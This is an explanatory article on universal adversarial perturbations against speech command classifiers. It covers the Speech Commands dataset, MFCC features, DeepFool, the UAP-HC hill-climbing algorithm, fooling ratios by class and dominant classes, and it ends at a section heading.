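# Universal adversarial attacks on speech command classifiers and whether people can hear them

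## Speech command classifiers and adversarial perturbations

A speech command classifier, also called a keyword spotter, is a program that assigns a short sound recording to one word from a fixed list, such as "yes", "left" or "stop". Phones and smart speakers run one all day to detect the phrase that wakes the voice assistant. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples. As with neural networks for images, someone who knows the network can compute a small change to the input that changes its answer. For speech, this change is a faint sound mixed into the recording, and a human listener still understands the word. The added sound is called an adversarial perturbation. A universal perturbation is a single sound that works on many recordings, including ones its maker never had.

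Vadillo and Santana (2019), in *Universal adversarial examples in speech command classification*, built the first universal perturbations for this task at the University of the Basque Country in Spain. The perturbations fooled a classifier on most clips of most commands and stayed under the loudness limit that researchers usually set. However, the University of the Basque Country's *Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning from being fooled* (2021) reports that 36 listeners later detected perturbations that were acceptable by the usual measures.

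### What the classifier is for

Voice assistants use a small model on the device to detect the trigger phrase, then send the audio that follows to a larger model on a server. *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) explains that sending audio from every device continuously would be expensive and put people's privacy at risk. The small model has to run on a weak processor without draining the battery. It must also avoid false triggers, since most of the audio it receives is background noise or unrelated talk. *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (López-Espejo, Tan and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, adds other uses for keyword spotting, such as routing phone calls and indexing audio archives.

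These models can be tiny. Jakuš and Džapo (2025), in *Implementing Keyword Spotting on the MCXN947 Microcontroller with Integrated NPU*, fitted a detector for the single word "Marvin" into about 30 kilobytes, and it classifies a clip in under four milliseconds. They report 97.06% accuracy, but "Marvin" is so rare in their test set that always answering "not Marvin" would score about 98%. More informatively, the compressed network caught 180 of the 195 "Marvin" clips and raised 309 false alarms on the 10,810 others.

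A real device also has a harder task than classifying isolated clips, because it must detect where each word starts. *Hardware-accelerated graph neural networks* (2026) uses "keyword spotting" only for finding words in a continuous stream and "word classification" for labelling a single recording. Systems usually process a stream by running the classifier repeatedly on a sliding window, about eight times a second in *Sub-Model Short-Term Memory Convolutions for Keyword Spotting Systems on Device* (2026). Warden's baseline network labelled 88.2% of isolated clips correctly but matched only 49% of the words in a ten-minute stream. Vadillo and Santana attacked isolated clips, so their results apply to the classifier within a voice interface, not to a finished product.

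### The Speech Commands dataset

Nearly all of this research uses the Speech Commands dataset, which Google released in August 2017 (Warden, 2017, *Launching the Speech Commands Dataset*). The first version had 64,727 clips of 30 short words from 1,881 speakers. The second, released in 2018, had 105,829 clips of 35 words from 2,618 speakers. *Continual Learning for Acoustic Event Classification* (2025) describes the dataset as the most famous open benchmark for keyword spotting.

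How Warden collected the clips matters for later questions about hearing. Volunteers spoke into their own phones and laptops through a web page, wherever they were, so the recordings carry ordinary room and microphone noise. Each recording lasted 1.5 seconds, and a tool extracted the loudest second, which tended to put the word in the middle with quieter sound on either side. One paid worker per clip then typed the word they heard, and Warden dropped every clip where the answer did not match the expected word, so at least one person understood the word in each remaining clip.

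The standard test has twelve classes: "yes", "no", "up", "down", "left", "right", "on", "off", "stop" and "go", plus "unknown" for any other word and "silence" for no speech. The "silence" clips contain noise, either generated by computer or taken from recordings of things like running water and machinery. Each class makes up about a twelfth of the test clips. Researchers still use this version of the task, for instance in *Cumsum-Composable Phase Transport for Low-Cost Streaming Keyword Spotting* (2026). Vadillo and Santana used it too. They describe the data as having 30 words, but they trained on the second version, which has 35. With twelve classes, this error affects only which words fall under "unknown".

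### From sound wave to label

A one-second clip sampled at 16 kHz is a list of 16,000 numbers. Each gives the height of the sound wave at one instant, as a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767. Networks can learn from this list directly, but most keyword spotters first convert it into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a more compact description.

Tang and Lin (2017), in *Honk*, document the procedure in Google's example code, on which Vadillo and Santana built their network. The program cuts the clip into windows of 30 milliseconds (480 numbers), starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, so that neighbouring windows overlap. Within each window, a Fourier transform works out how much energy the sound has at each frequency. If $X[k]$ is the transform's output at frequency step $k$ and $N$ is its length, the power there is

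$$P[k] = \frac{1}{N}\,|X[k]|^2.$$

Next, a bank of filters (40 in Jakuš and Džapo's system) adds up the power in bands that follow the mel scale, a pitch scale whose steps sound equal to listeners. A common formula for it is $m = 2595\,\log_{10}(1 + f/700)$, with $f$ in hertz. The range from 100 to 200 Hz covers about 133 mels, while 4,000 to 4,100 Hz covers only about 24, so the bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. The program takes the logarithm of the energy in each band, and a cosine transform then turns these values into less redundant coefficients.

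Tang and Lin keep 40 coefficients per window, which gives a table of 101 rows by 40 columns. Their pipeline first filters the sound to the range from 20 Hz to 4 kHz, so changes to higher frequencies have little effect on the classifier. A perturbation must therefore change the sound in the range that contains most of the speech.

A small convolutional network then processes the table much as it would an image. In Tang and Lin's full model, the first layer slides 64 small filters across the table, each covering 20 rows and 8 columns, and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. A second layer does the same to the output of the first. The last layer combines everything into twelve scores $z_1, \dots, z_{12}$, which the softmax function turns into probabilities:

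$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{12} e^{z_k}}.$$

The network outputs the class with the highest probability. It processes the whole one-second clip at once, so a perturbation anywhere in the clip can affect the label, even in the quiet stretches before and after the word.

Vadillo and Santana's network, with two convolutional layers of this sort, reached 85.5% accuracy in 2019. Accuracy ranged by class from 99.5% on "silence" and 94.0% on "yes" down to 74.6% on "no" and 66.4% on "unknown". Newer networks do better. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) reports 94.56% on the same twelve classes for a much deeper convolutional network with about 24 million parameters.

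The highest scores come from transformers, the family of networks behind today's language models. Gong, Chung and Glass (2021), in *AST*, cut a picture of the clip's frequencies over time into overlapping square patches and let the network relate every patch to every other. Their Audio Spectrogram Transformer scored 98.11%, and Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, report 98.37% for the same design. Both scores are for telling all 35 words apart, without the "unknown" class that the 2019 network handled worst, so they are not directly comparable with 85.5%.

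These networks are still easy to fool despite their high accuracy on clean clips. Bhattacharya and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each clip and made the transformer with 98.37% accuracy misclassify 96.58% of the clips.

### What counts as an adversarial perturbation

Write $f$ for the classifier and $x$ for a clean clip, meaning the original recording as a list of 16,000 numbers. An attacker adds a second list $v$, the perturbation, number by number:

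$$x' = x + v.$$

In the definition that Vadillo and Santana use, $x'$ is an adversarial example if the classifier labelled $x$ correctly, if

$$f(x') \neq f(x),$$

and if $\varphi(x, x') \leq \varepsilon$, where $\varphi$ is some measure of distortion and $\varepsilon$ is the most that the attacker allows. The requirement of a correct first answer removes clips that the network gets wrong anyway, which for the 2019 network means about one in seven.

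The limit on distortion is the weak point. The attacker wants people to keep hearing the original word and nothing suspicious, but no formula expresses that condition directly, so $\varphi$ has to stand in for it. Work on images mostly uses Lp norms, a family of measures for the size of a change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, and the L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. Applied to sound, these norms can treat very different changes as equal. A steady noise that changes each of the 16,000 numbers by 100 has the same L2 norm as a click that changes only one number, by 12,649.

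The effect of a perturbation also depends on the particular pattern of its changes, not only on their size. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) compared a universal perturbation with random noise on a system that transcribes speech. With the largest change set to 100 for both, the perturbation succeeded on 65% of recordings, and the noise did far worse.

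The attacker applies these perturbations after training and doesn't change the network. In a poisoning attack, which Thebaud and colleagues defend against, the attacker instead slips altered clips into the training data.

### Kinds of attack

An individual perturbation is made for one clip and is not expected to work on others. The attacker needs the recording first, and then time to compute the perturbation. In tests by Bhattacharya and colleagues, one well-known iterative method took about 13 seconds per one-second clip, though their own generator took less than 7 milliseconds. With a universal perturbation, the attacker doesn't need the clip and can prepare the sound in advance, then add it to whatever someone says later. Vadillo and Santana also consider narrower versions. The narrowest is the single-class universal perturbation, which has to work only on clips of one command, such as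 "yes". Since no universal perturbation works every time, the measure of success is the fooling ratio, the share of correctly classified clips whose label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a chosen label $t$, so that $f(x') = t$, such as turning "left" into "right". On the twelve-class task, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of eleven labels, but a targeted attack with only one. The difference in success rates can be large. In Bhattacharya and colleagues' experiment, projected gradient descent, a standard method that improves a perturbation in small steps, produced a wrong label on 45.65% of clips but the chosen label on only 12.63%. Vadillo and Santana's universal perturbations are untargeted.

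In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the network, including its gradients. The gradient shows how a small change to each of the 16,000 numbers in the clip would affect the network's scores, so the attacker can use it to choose an efficient perturbation. The gradient has to pass back through the whole MFCC computation to reach the sound wave. Vadillo and Santana identify this step as the main difficulty in applying image attacks to audio, and they assume a version of the computation that gradients can pass through.

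A black-box attacker has no such access. The attacker can try many changes and observe the classifier's outputs, as Alzantot and colleagues did in 2018 in the first attack on this task, or compute the perturbation on a known network and hope that it transfers to the target. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, use transfer, applying ready-made universal perturbations from one network to a speaker recognition system of a different design.

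### One label or a whole transcript

Universal perturbations against transcription systems appeared in the same year as those against command classifiers, but success is defined differently for them. A transcription system maps a sequence of short stretches of sound to a sequence of characters, and errors can accumulate along the way. Neekhara and colleagues counted an attack as successful when correcting the text would require inserting, deleting or replacing more than a set share of its characters. If "turn the light on" comes out as "turn the night on", one character in 17 is wrong, which is a small error by this measure even though the meaning has changed.

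A speech command classifier assigns one label to the whole clip, so a perturbation either changes that label or leaves it as it was. Vadillo and Santana point out that transcription offers exponentially more ways to be wrong, whereas a classifier has only a few possible outputs. Success against one kind of system is therefore weak evidence about the other, and attacks on speech command classifiers need to be tested on those classifiers directly.

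### Loudness, and why it matters that nobody notices

Audio researchers usually state the size of a perturbation in decibels (dB). A decibel figure expresses a ratio. For two amplitudes $a$ and $b$, meaning heights of the sound wave, the difference in level is

$$20\,\log_{10}(a/b) \ \text{dB}.$$

A factor of 10 in amplitude is 20 dB, a factor of 100 is 40 dB, and a factor of 2 is about 6 dB. The relative level is negative when the perturbation is smaller than the clip, so a perturbation with a thirtieth of the clip's amplitude is at about −30 dB. A universal perturbation is the same for every clip, so its relative level depends on the clip and is 6 dB higher for a recording with half the amplitude. The ratio also doesn't account for playback volume, which affects what a listener can hear.

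An adversarial perturbation is especially dangerous because a person hears a plain "yes" and has no reason to suspect that the machine has registered "no". A perturbation that everyone can hear may still stop a device from obeying, but a shout or a vacuum cleaner may do the same without any knowledge of neural networks. Someone who notices an odd hiss can also repeat the command or switch the device off. Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, accordingly argue that a high fooling rate is of little use to an attacker if people can detect the perturbation. However, people can notice a noise without suspecting an attack, and clips recorded on phones and laptops are already noisy.

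The individual perturbations that Vadillo and Santana first tried against this task were, in their judgement, undoubtedly imperceptible, so audibility was hardly an issue. A universal perturbation needs more distortion because a single sound has to fool the classifier on clips from many different speakers.

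## Building a universal perturbation from many small ones

Vadillo and Santana built their universal perturbations by adding up many small changes. They started with a signal of zeros, took one training clip, and computed roughly the smallest change that would alter its label. They added that change to the signal, then took the next clip and computed the smallest further change needed to alter that clip's label. After thousands of steps, the running total is a single sound that makes the network mislabel many different clips.

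Both parts of the method come from work on images. The DeepFool algorithm finds the perturbation for one clip, and a second algorithm combines the perturbations while keeping the total small. Vadillo and Santana added a rule for discarding perturbations that make the attack worse overall.

### DeepFool: the shortest way out for one clip

A clip of 16,000 numbers is a point in a space with 16,000 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions and gives every point in a region the same label. To change a clip's label, an attacker has to move its point across a boundary, and the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm is the shortest such move. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gave a fast way to approximate this move.

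The problem is easy when the boundary is flat. Suppose there are two classes and the sign of a single score $s(x) = w^\top x + b$ decides between them. The boundary is the set of points where the score is zero, and the shortest path to it runs at a right angle:

$$r = -\frac{s(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

The length of this move is $|s(x)|/\|w\|_2$, the score divided by how fast it changes. If the score is 2 and falls by 4 for each unit of distance, the boundary is half a unit away.

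With twelve classes there are eleven boundaries to consider. Let $t$ be the clip's current label and $z_j$ the network's score for class $j$ before the softmax. At the current point $x_i$, DeepFool computes for every other class the gap in score and the gradient of that gap:

$$g_j = z_j(x_i) - z_t(x_i), \qquad w_j = \nabla z_j(x_i) - \nabla z_t(x_i).$$

If the boundary were flat, its distance would be $|g_j|/\|w_j\|_2$. DeepFool picks the class $\ell$ with the nearest boundary,

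$$\ell = \arg\min_{j \neq t} \frac{|g_j|}{\|w_j\|_2},$$

and moves the clip slightly past it:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + (1+\eta)\,\frac{|g_\ell|}{\|w_\ell\|_2^2}\,w_\ell.$$

The class with the nearest decision boundary may not be the one with the second-highest score. Suppose that for a "yes" clip, "no" trails by 1 point and the gap closes by 0.5 per unit of distance, while "go" trails by 3 points and the gap closes by 6. The boundary with "no" is then 2 units away and the boundary with "go" is half a unit away, so DeepFool moves the clip towards "go".

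A neural network's boundaries are curved, so the flat estimate is reliable only close to the clip. DeepFool therefore recomputes the gradients after each step until the label changes. With two classes, the procedure is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero.

The overshoot factor $1+\eta$ extends each step past the estimated boundary, because the label may not change at the boundary itself, where two scores are equal. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' original version multiplied the finished perturbation by 1.02. Vadillo and Santana's formula applies the factor at every step, with $\eta = 0.1$, so each step goes 10% further than the estimated distance.

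DeepFool is greedy, meaning it takes the step that looks best each time without planning ahead, so it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. In practice, it finds much smaller perturbations than cruder methods do. On the image network GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average perturbation of 0.19% of the image's norm, against 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. In Vadillo and Santana's tests on the speech command network, DeepFool changed the label of 99.9% of the clips.

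### Getting the gradient back to the sound wave

DeepFool needs the gradient of each score with respect to the sound wave, but the network itself starts from the table of MFCCs. If $m$ is the table and $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of its entries with respect to the samples, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x z_j = J(x)^\top\, \nabla_m z_j.$$

Vadillo and Santana appear to contradict themselves by describing the mel-frequency transformation as non-differentiable while assuming, for their attack, that the whole classifier is differentiable from sound wave to label.

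The mathematics supports the assumption. Windowing the clip, taking the Fourier transform, summing the energy in each mel band and applying the cosine transform are all linear operations with constant derivatives. Squaring the magnitude at each frequency is smooth, and so is taking the logarithm as long as the band contains some energy.

Early work on this task often took the opposite view. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) attacked a speech command network of the same design and wrote that there was no efficient way to compute gradients through the spectrogram and MFCC layers. They instead used a genetic algorithm, which tries random changes and recombines the most successful ones. According to *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018), an earlier attack had failed at the same step and could produce altered spectrograms but not altered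 sound.

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, removed the obstacle for a transcription system by differentiating through every step from the sound samples to the final loss. In Carlini's public code of the same name, a function rebuilds the MFCC computation from basic TensorFlow operations, each with a known derivative. It also adds a tiny constant before taking the logarithm, so that a band with no energy doesn't lead to the logarithm of zero.

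The real difficulty was that TensorFlow's ready-made MFCC routine had no gradient registered, so the program could not differentiate through it. A developer explained this in a bug report on the same transcription system, which Lightrun reproduces under the title *C++ MFCC implementation*. Vadillo and Santana built their classifier on Carlini's code and Google's example, which is probably why they could assume a differentiable system. Their remark about non-differentiability is true of the ready-made routine but not of the MFCC function itself.

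A rebuilt routine does not always give the same numbers as the original. When the developer in the bug report ran both on one recording, the spectrograms agreed almost exactly, but the first coefficient in one window was −9.5 with the original routine and −16.4 with the rebuilt one. A perturbation computed with one version may therefore lose some of its effect on a device that uses another.

An attacker can still mount a gradient attack on a classifier when one step has no usable derivative. The attacker runs the real step in the forward pass and uses the gradient of a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues use this technique against several defences in their study of speaker recognition systems.

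The logarithm also influences where a perturbation is likely to go. When the energy $E$ in a band changes by a small amount $\Delta E$, its logarithm changes by about $\Delta E/E$. A faint added sound therefore changes the logarithm much more in a nearly empty band than in one full of speech. This makes the coefficients most sensitive in quiet bands and in the quiet stretches before and after the word. How much DeepFool concentrates the perturbation there depends on how much weight the network gives to those parts of the table.

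### Adding up the pushes

DeepFool produces an individual perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, turned it into a tool for finding universal ones. Their algorithm, presented at a conference in 2017, starts with $v = 0$ and goes through a set $X$ of training examples one at a time. If $v$ already changes the label of example $x_i$, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it looks for the smallest extra push that works on top of $v$:

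$$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x_i + v + r) \neq f(x_i).$$

DeepFool supplies an approximate answer, starting from $x_i + v$ instead of from $x_i$. The algorithm then updates the perturbation:

$$v \leftarrow P_\xi(v + \Delta v_i).$$

Here $P_\xi$ is a projection, which keeps the total from growing with every example. All perturbations with a norm of at most $\xi$ form a ball around zero. If the new total lies outside the ball, the projection replaces it with the nearest point inside. For the L2 norm, this means scaling the whole perturbation down until it fits:

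$$P_\xi(v) = v \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\xi}{\|v\|_2}\right).$$

For the L∞ norm, the projection clips each value of the perturbation to the range $[-\xi, \xi]$. After each pass through $X$, the algorithm measures the fooling ratio on the whole set and stops once the ratio reaches a chosen target.

A simpler method is to compute a separate perturbation for each example and add them together. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this on an image network and found that the sum fooled the network on far fewer images than a universal perturbation of similar size. Their algorithm instead starts from the running total at each example and adds only the further change needed to fool the network on that example.

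They computed perturbations from 10,000 images and tested them on 50,000 others. No pixel value changed by more than 10, while the largest value in an image averages about 250. The perturbations changed the label of 78% to 94% of the new images, depending on which of six networks they attacked. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, for a network with 1,000 classes, still changed the label of more than 30% of new images.

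If the pushes for different images pointed in unrelated directions, each would do little for the other images, and adding them might not work. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that for most of the images they examined, the direction of the shortest way out lies close to a subspace with few dimensions, so the boundaries near different images have a lot in common. A random perturbation fooled one network on 10% of images, while a random perturbation of the same size from within the subspace fooled it on nearly 38%. The algorithm's own perturbation fooled it on 85%. The evidence for this explanation comes from images, and Vadillo and Santana leave the search for such a subspace in audio to future work.

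The result depends on the order of the examples. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the training set, they got clearly different perturbations that still met the same limits. The algorithm searches for a universal perturbation that fits inside the ball and fools the network often enough, not for the smallest one.

It also does not specify which wrong label the examples should receive, but most of the images in these tests ended up in a few dominant classes. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020) later studied this effect in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*.

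### Keeping only the pushes that help

When Vadillo and Santana applied this update rule to speech commands, the fooling ratio became highly unstable from one update to the next. The rule checks only that a push fools the classifier on the current clip, and the projection can undo even that. The push also moves all the other clips, and some of them may return to their correct labels. Once the perturbation reaches the edge of the ball, the projection also shrinks the contributions from earlier clips.

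They therefore added a test before each update and named the new version UAP-HC, where HC stands for hill climbing. For each training clip $x_i$, it works as follows:

1. If $v$ already changes the clip's label, go on to the next clip.
2. Otherwise run DeepFool from $x_i + v$ to get the extra push $\Delta v_i$.
3. Compute the candidate $v' = P_\xi(v + \Delta v_i)$.
4. Measure the fooling ratio of $v'$ on the whole training set.
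5. Replace $v$ with $v'$ only if this ratio is higher than the current one.

The fooling ratio on the training clips can no longer fall, but the search can get stuck. It rejects a push that fools one new clip but stops fooling another, even if that push would have made later gains possible. Moving a hundred clips most of the way to a boundary doesn't count as progress either, because the ratio counts only labels that have changed.

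Other researchers kept the original update rule, without the test, but replaced DeepFool with other methods for the single-clip step. They include Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, and Neekhara and colleagues, in their attack on transcription. Vadillo and Santana therefore suggest that hill climbing may be unnecessary for other audio tasks.

There are other ways to reduce the instability. *AudioFool* (2023) still uses DeepFool but combines the pushes from a small batch of clips before each update. It also adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous update's direction, so a push that helps only one clip has less influence. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant for images that chooses a push in a similar direction to the previous one, rather than the smallest push. This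 raised the fooling ratio by 9% over the original algorithm, which suggests that the best push for one example is often a poor choice for the whole set.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that clips have only two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and that a linear classifier has three classes with the scores

$$z_{\text{yes}} = 0, \qquad z_{\text{no}} = -a, \qquad z_{\text{stop}} = -b.$$

A clip gets the label "yes" when $a$ and $b$ are both positive. If either is negative, the label is "no" when $a$ is smaller and "stop" when $b$ is smaller. The training set has three clips, all labelled "yes": A at (1, 3), B at (0.5, 2) and C at (3, 1). The overshoot is 0.1 and the L2 bound is 1.2.

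UAP-HC starts with clip A. The boundary with "no" is 1 unit away and the boundary with "stop" is 3 units away, so DeepFool pushes A towards "no" by $1.1 \times 1$. The candidate perturbation, (−1.1, 0), has length 1.1 and lies inside the ball, so the projection leaves it unchanged. Adding it moves A to (−0.1, 3), which is classified as "no", and also changes B's label to "no". The fooling ratio rises from 0 to 2/3, so UAP-HC accepts the update. It then skips B because its label has already changed.

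Clip C, with the perturbation added, is at (1.9, 1) and is still classified as "yes". Its nearest boundary is now the one with "stop", 1 unit away, so DeepFool gives an extra push of (0, −1.1). Adding this push to the perturbation gives (−1.1, −1.1). Its length is about 1.56, which is too long, so the projection scales it down to (−0.849, −0.849).

| Clip | Original position | With (−1.1, 0) | With (−0.849, −0.849) |
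|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3), yes | (−0.1, 3), no | (0.151, 2.151), yes |
| B | (0.5, 2), yes | (−0.6, 2), no | (−0.349, 1.151), no |
| C | (3, 1), yes | (1.9, 1), yes | (2.151, 0.151), yes |
| Fooling ratio | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The scaled-down candidate is no longer large enough to change C's classification, and it no longer changes A's either. The fooling ratio would fall to 1/3, so UAP-HC rejects the update and keeps (−1.1, 0).

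The original algorithm would have accepted it. On the next pass, the algorithm would push for A and then for C again, but each time the projection would shrink the total too much for the push to succeed, leaving the ratio at 1/3. No perturbation in this ball can change all three labels, because A needs a shift of more than 1 in the first number and C needs a shift of more than 1 in the second, which together require a length of more than 1.41.

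The order matters here as well. If UAP-HC takes the clips in the order C, A, B, it accepts the push for C, rejects the one for A and accepts the one for B. The final perturbation is quite different, about (−0.537, −1.073), and fools the classifier on B and C instead of A and B. The fooling ratio is again 2/3.

### Settings and cost

Vadillo and Santana used these settings throughout:

| Setting | Value |
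|---|---|
| Bound on the L2 norm ($\xi$) | 0.1 |
| DeepFool overshoot ($\eta$) | 0.1 |
| Most DeepFool steps per clip | 100 |
| Most passes through the training clips | 5 |
| Fooling ratio at which the search stops | 90% |

The bound of 0.1 makes sense only if the samples are scaled between −1 and 1. The paper describes whole-number samples up to 32,768, and on that scale a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.1 could not change any sample by a full unit. On the −1 to 1 scale, a perturbation spread evenly over the clip can change each of the 16,000 samples by about 0.0008, or about 26 units on the whole-number scale.

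The bound limits the perturbation's total energy but not when that energy occurs, and it is the same for loud and quiet clips. *AudioFool* sets its limit relative to the average power of the recordings in the dataset, which also gives one limit for all clips. UAP-HC does not use the usual loudness limit in decibels. Vadillo and Santana measured the loudness of their perturbations only after building them.

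Hill climbing makes the search take much more computation. The training set for a perturbation aimed at two commands has 1,000 clips, 500 for each. The original algorithm measures the fooling ratio once per pass, which takes 1,000 classifications. UAP-HC measures it for every candidate, up to 1,000 times per pass, so it may need a million classifications per pass and five million in all. Doubling the number of training clips would quadruple that total.

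DeepFool adds further computation. Each of its steps requires twelve gradients, one for each class, so a clip that used all 100 steps would require 1,200. Most of this work must be done one clip at a time, because each new perturbation depends on the universal perturbation built up so far. Zhang and colleagues criticise the original image algorithm for the same reason and count DeepFool among the slower attacks. In their comparison, later methods that compute the perturbation directly from gradients over batches of images were simpler and fooled most networks more often.

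Vadillo and Santana drew their training clips at random from the data on which they had trained the network, so their attacker knows both the network and its training data. They ran every search five times with different clips and reported the perturbation with the highest fooling ratio on its own training clips. They did not use the test clips to choose it, so its fooling ratio on those clips is a fair measure of how well it works on new recordings. Even the most successful perturbation reached 87.8% on its training clips, so the searches stopped at the limit of five passes without reaching the 90% target.

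## Which commands and which models are fooled

Vadillo and Santana sort universal perturbations into three levels by the number of classes they have to work on. A level 1 perturbation has to work on a single class, a level 2 perturbation on several chosen classes, and a level 3 perturbation on all twelve. They built all three kinds with UAP-HC under the same size limit, so a looser limit does not explain the differences between levels.

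### One command at a time

Single-class perturbations worked well on most commands. The fooling ratios below are for new clips. The means come from Vadillo and Santana's 2020 paper on the same perturbations.

| Class | One class, best of five | One class, mean of five | All twelve classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | 84% | 79% | 66% |
| go | 80% | 81% | 63% |
| on | 76% | 53% | 57% |
| up | 75% | 75% | 62% |
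| yes | 74% | 66% | 66% |
| off | 73% | 71% | 69% |
| unknown | 73% | 74% | 62% |
| down | 66% | 65% | 45% |
| right | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| stop | 62% | 57% | 43% |
| left | 50% | 41% | 0% |
| silence | 19% | 20% | 19% |

Picking the best of five perturbations made little difference for most classes, but for "on", a typical perturbation fooled the network on about half the clips and the best one fooled it on three quarters.

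The perturbation rarely makes the network label a "silence" clip as a word, because it only adds a little more noise to a clip that is already just noise. This holds even though the clips are quiet, which makes the perturbation larger relative to them than to any spoken command.

On clean clips, the network most often misclassifies "unknown", "no" and "go", and all three are easy to attack. This suggests that a command is vulnerable when the network has learned it badly, but the pattern is weak. "Yes" and "up" have clean accuracies above 90%, and their perturbations still fool the network on about three quarters of clips. The correlation between accuracy and fooling ratio is about −0.6 across the twelve classes. Without "silence" it is about −0.4, which could easily be chance with eleven classes.

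### Two commands, and all twelve

For level 2, Vadillo and Santana tried six of the 66 possible pairs, including words that sound alike and words that don't.

| Pair | Both classes | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| no, go | 68% | 73% | 64% |
| no, up | 66% | 71% | 62% |
| up, off | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| unknown, stop | 47% | 51% | 45% |
| yes, left | 37% | 71% | 0% |
| silence, unknown | 36% | 17% | 64% |

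Perturbations built for two words worked best when the words rhymed, but the one for "no" and "up", which sound nothing alike, did almost as well. Some of the totals combine very uneven results for the two words. The perturbation for "yes" and "left" fooled the classifier on 71% of the "yes" clips, nearly as many as one built for "yes" alone, but on none of the "left" clips.

At level 3, the fooling rate for "left" again stayed at 0%, while half of the other classes exceeded 60%. The published total of 46.64% seems to be a misprint. Weighting the class rates by the number of correctly classified clips gives 49.64%, and Vadillo and Santana describe the total as near 50%. The same weighting exactly reproduces their total for a second network. With the level 3 perturbation, the first network still labels at least 43% of all test clips correctly, down from 85.5%.

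Even the corrected figure is from the best of five attempts. In their later paper on dominant classes, Vadillo and colleagues built ten more all-class perturbations with the same size limit. These had fooling ratios of 30% to 46%, with a mean of 38%.

### Does the task get harder with more commands?

Vadillo and Santana write in the abstract of their 2019 paper that effective perturbations become less feasible as universality increases. They qualify this in the discussion, where they write that level 3 is not necessarily harder than level 2. This is right, since the level 3 total of about 50% is higher than the totals for three of the six pairs.

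The totals depend heavily on the choice of pairs, so comparing the same class across levels is more informative. The six pairs, with two classes each, give twelve such comparisons. Going from a single-class perturbation to a pair perturbation weakened the attack in all twelve, by 15 percentage points on average, or by 12 if "left" is excluded. Going from two classes to all twelve made almost no difference. The pair perturbation did better than the all-class one in eight comparisons, worse in three and the same in one, and the average gap was about 0.1 points.

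The amount of training data also changed between levels. Single-class perturbations were trained on 1,000 clips of their class, and pair perturbations on 500 clips of each class. Some of the drop from one class to two may therefore come from having half as many clips of each. The published level 3 figures are consistent with 100 clips per class, the number that Vadillo and colleagues used later. This makes the level 3 result more impressive, because the all-class perturbation matched the pair perturbations with about a fifth as many clips per class.

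Fooling a classifier on twelve classes with a single perturbation is no harder than fooling it on two. This could be because the perturbation moves clips of most classes towards the same wrong label, so each additional class adds little difficulty. The exception is the class that has that label.

### Dominant classes

Vadillo and colleagues call such a label a dominant class. The same thing happens with images. For a perturbation $v$, the relevant quantity is the probability that a clip from any other class receives label $j$:

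$$p_j^v = P\big[f(x+v) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big].$$

Their definition requires this probability to be at least one third. If a perturbation changed every label and spread the clips evenly over the eleven wrong labels, each wrong label would get one eleventh of the clips.

For six of the ten all-class perturbations, the network's most common wrong label was "left", which accounted for 59% to 94% of the changed clips. The most common wrong label was "unknown" for three others and "up" for the last one. Pushing a clip toward the label it should already get only makes the network more confident in the correct answer. The six perturbations that favored "left" had fooling ratios between 0% and 4% on "left" clips. The one that favored "up" had a fooling ratio of 29% on "left" clips and 0% on "up" clips.

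This very probably explains the zeros from 2019. The evidence is strong but indirect, because the 2019 paper doesn't report which wrong labels the clips received. The clean accuracies in the two papers agree to two decimal places for every class, which suggests that the network is the same, and the method and size limit are also the same. The perturbation for "yes" and "left" probably worked by turning "yes" into "left".

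A perturbation built only for "left" clips can still change the label of up to half of them, because it can push in another direction. But "left" has the lowest single-class result of any spoken command, so dominance may not be the only reason it is hard to attack.

Vadillo and colleagues then tried to prevent the effect by modifying DeepFool to ignore the boundary with "left" and making the search reject pushes that ended in that class. "Unknown" became the most common wrong label in nine of ten new perturbations. When they blocked both classes, the most common wrong label was "up" in seven cases, "right" in two and "go" in one. A dominant class still appeared every time, and the mean fooling ratio fell from 37.9% to 34.9% with "left" blocked and to 33.8% with both blocked. Vadillo and colleagues suggest that preventing dominant classes could make attacks more effective, since attacks never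 work on inputs from the dominant class. Their experiment does not support this, at least for the method they used.

### Where the pull comes from

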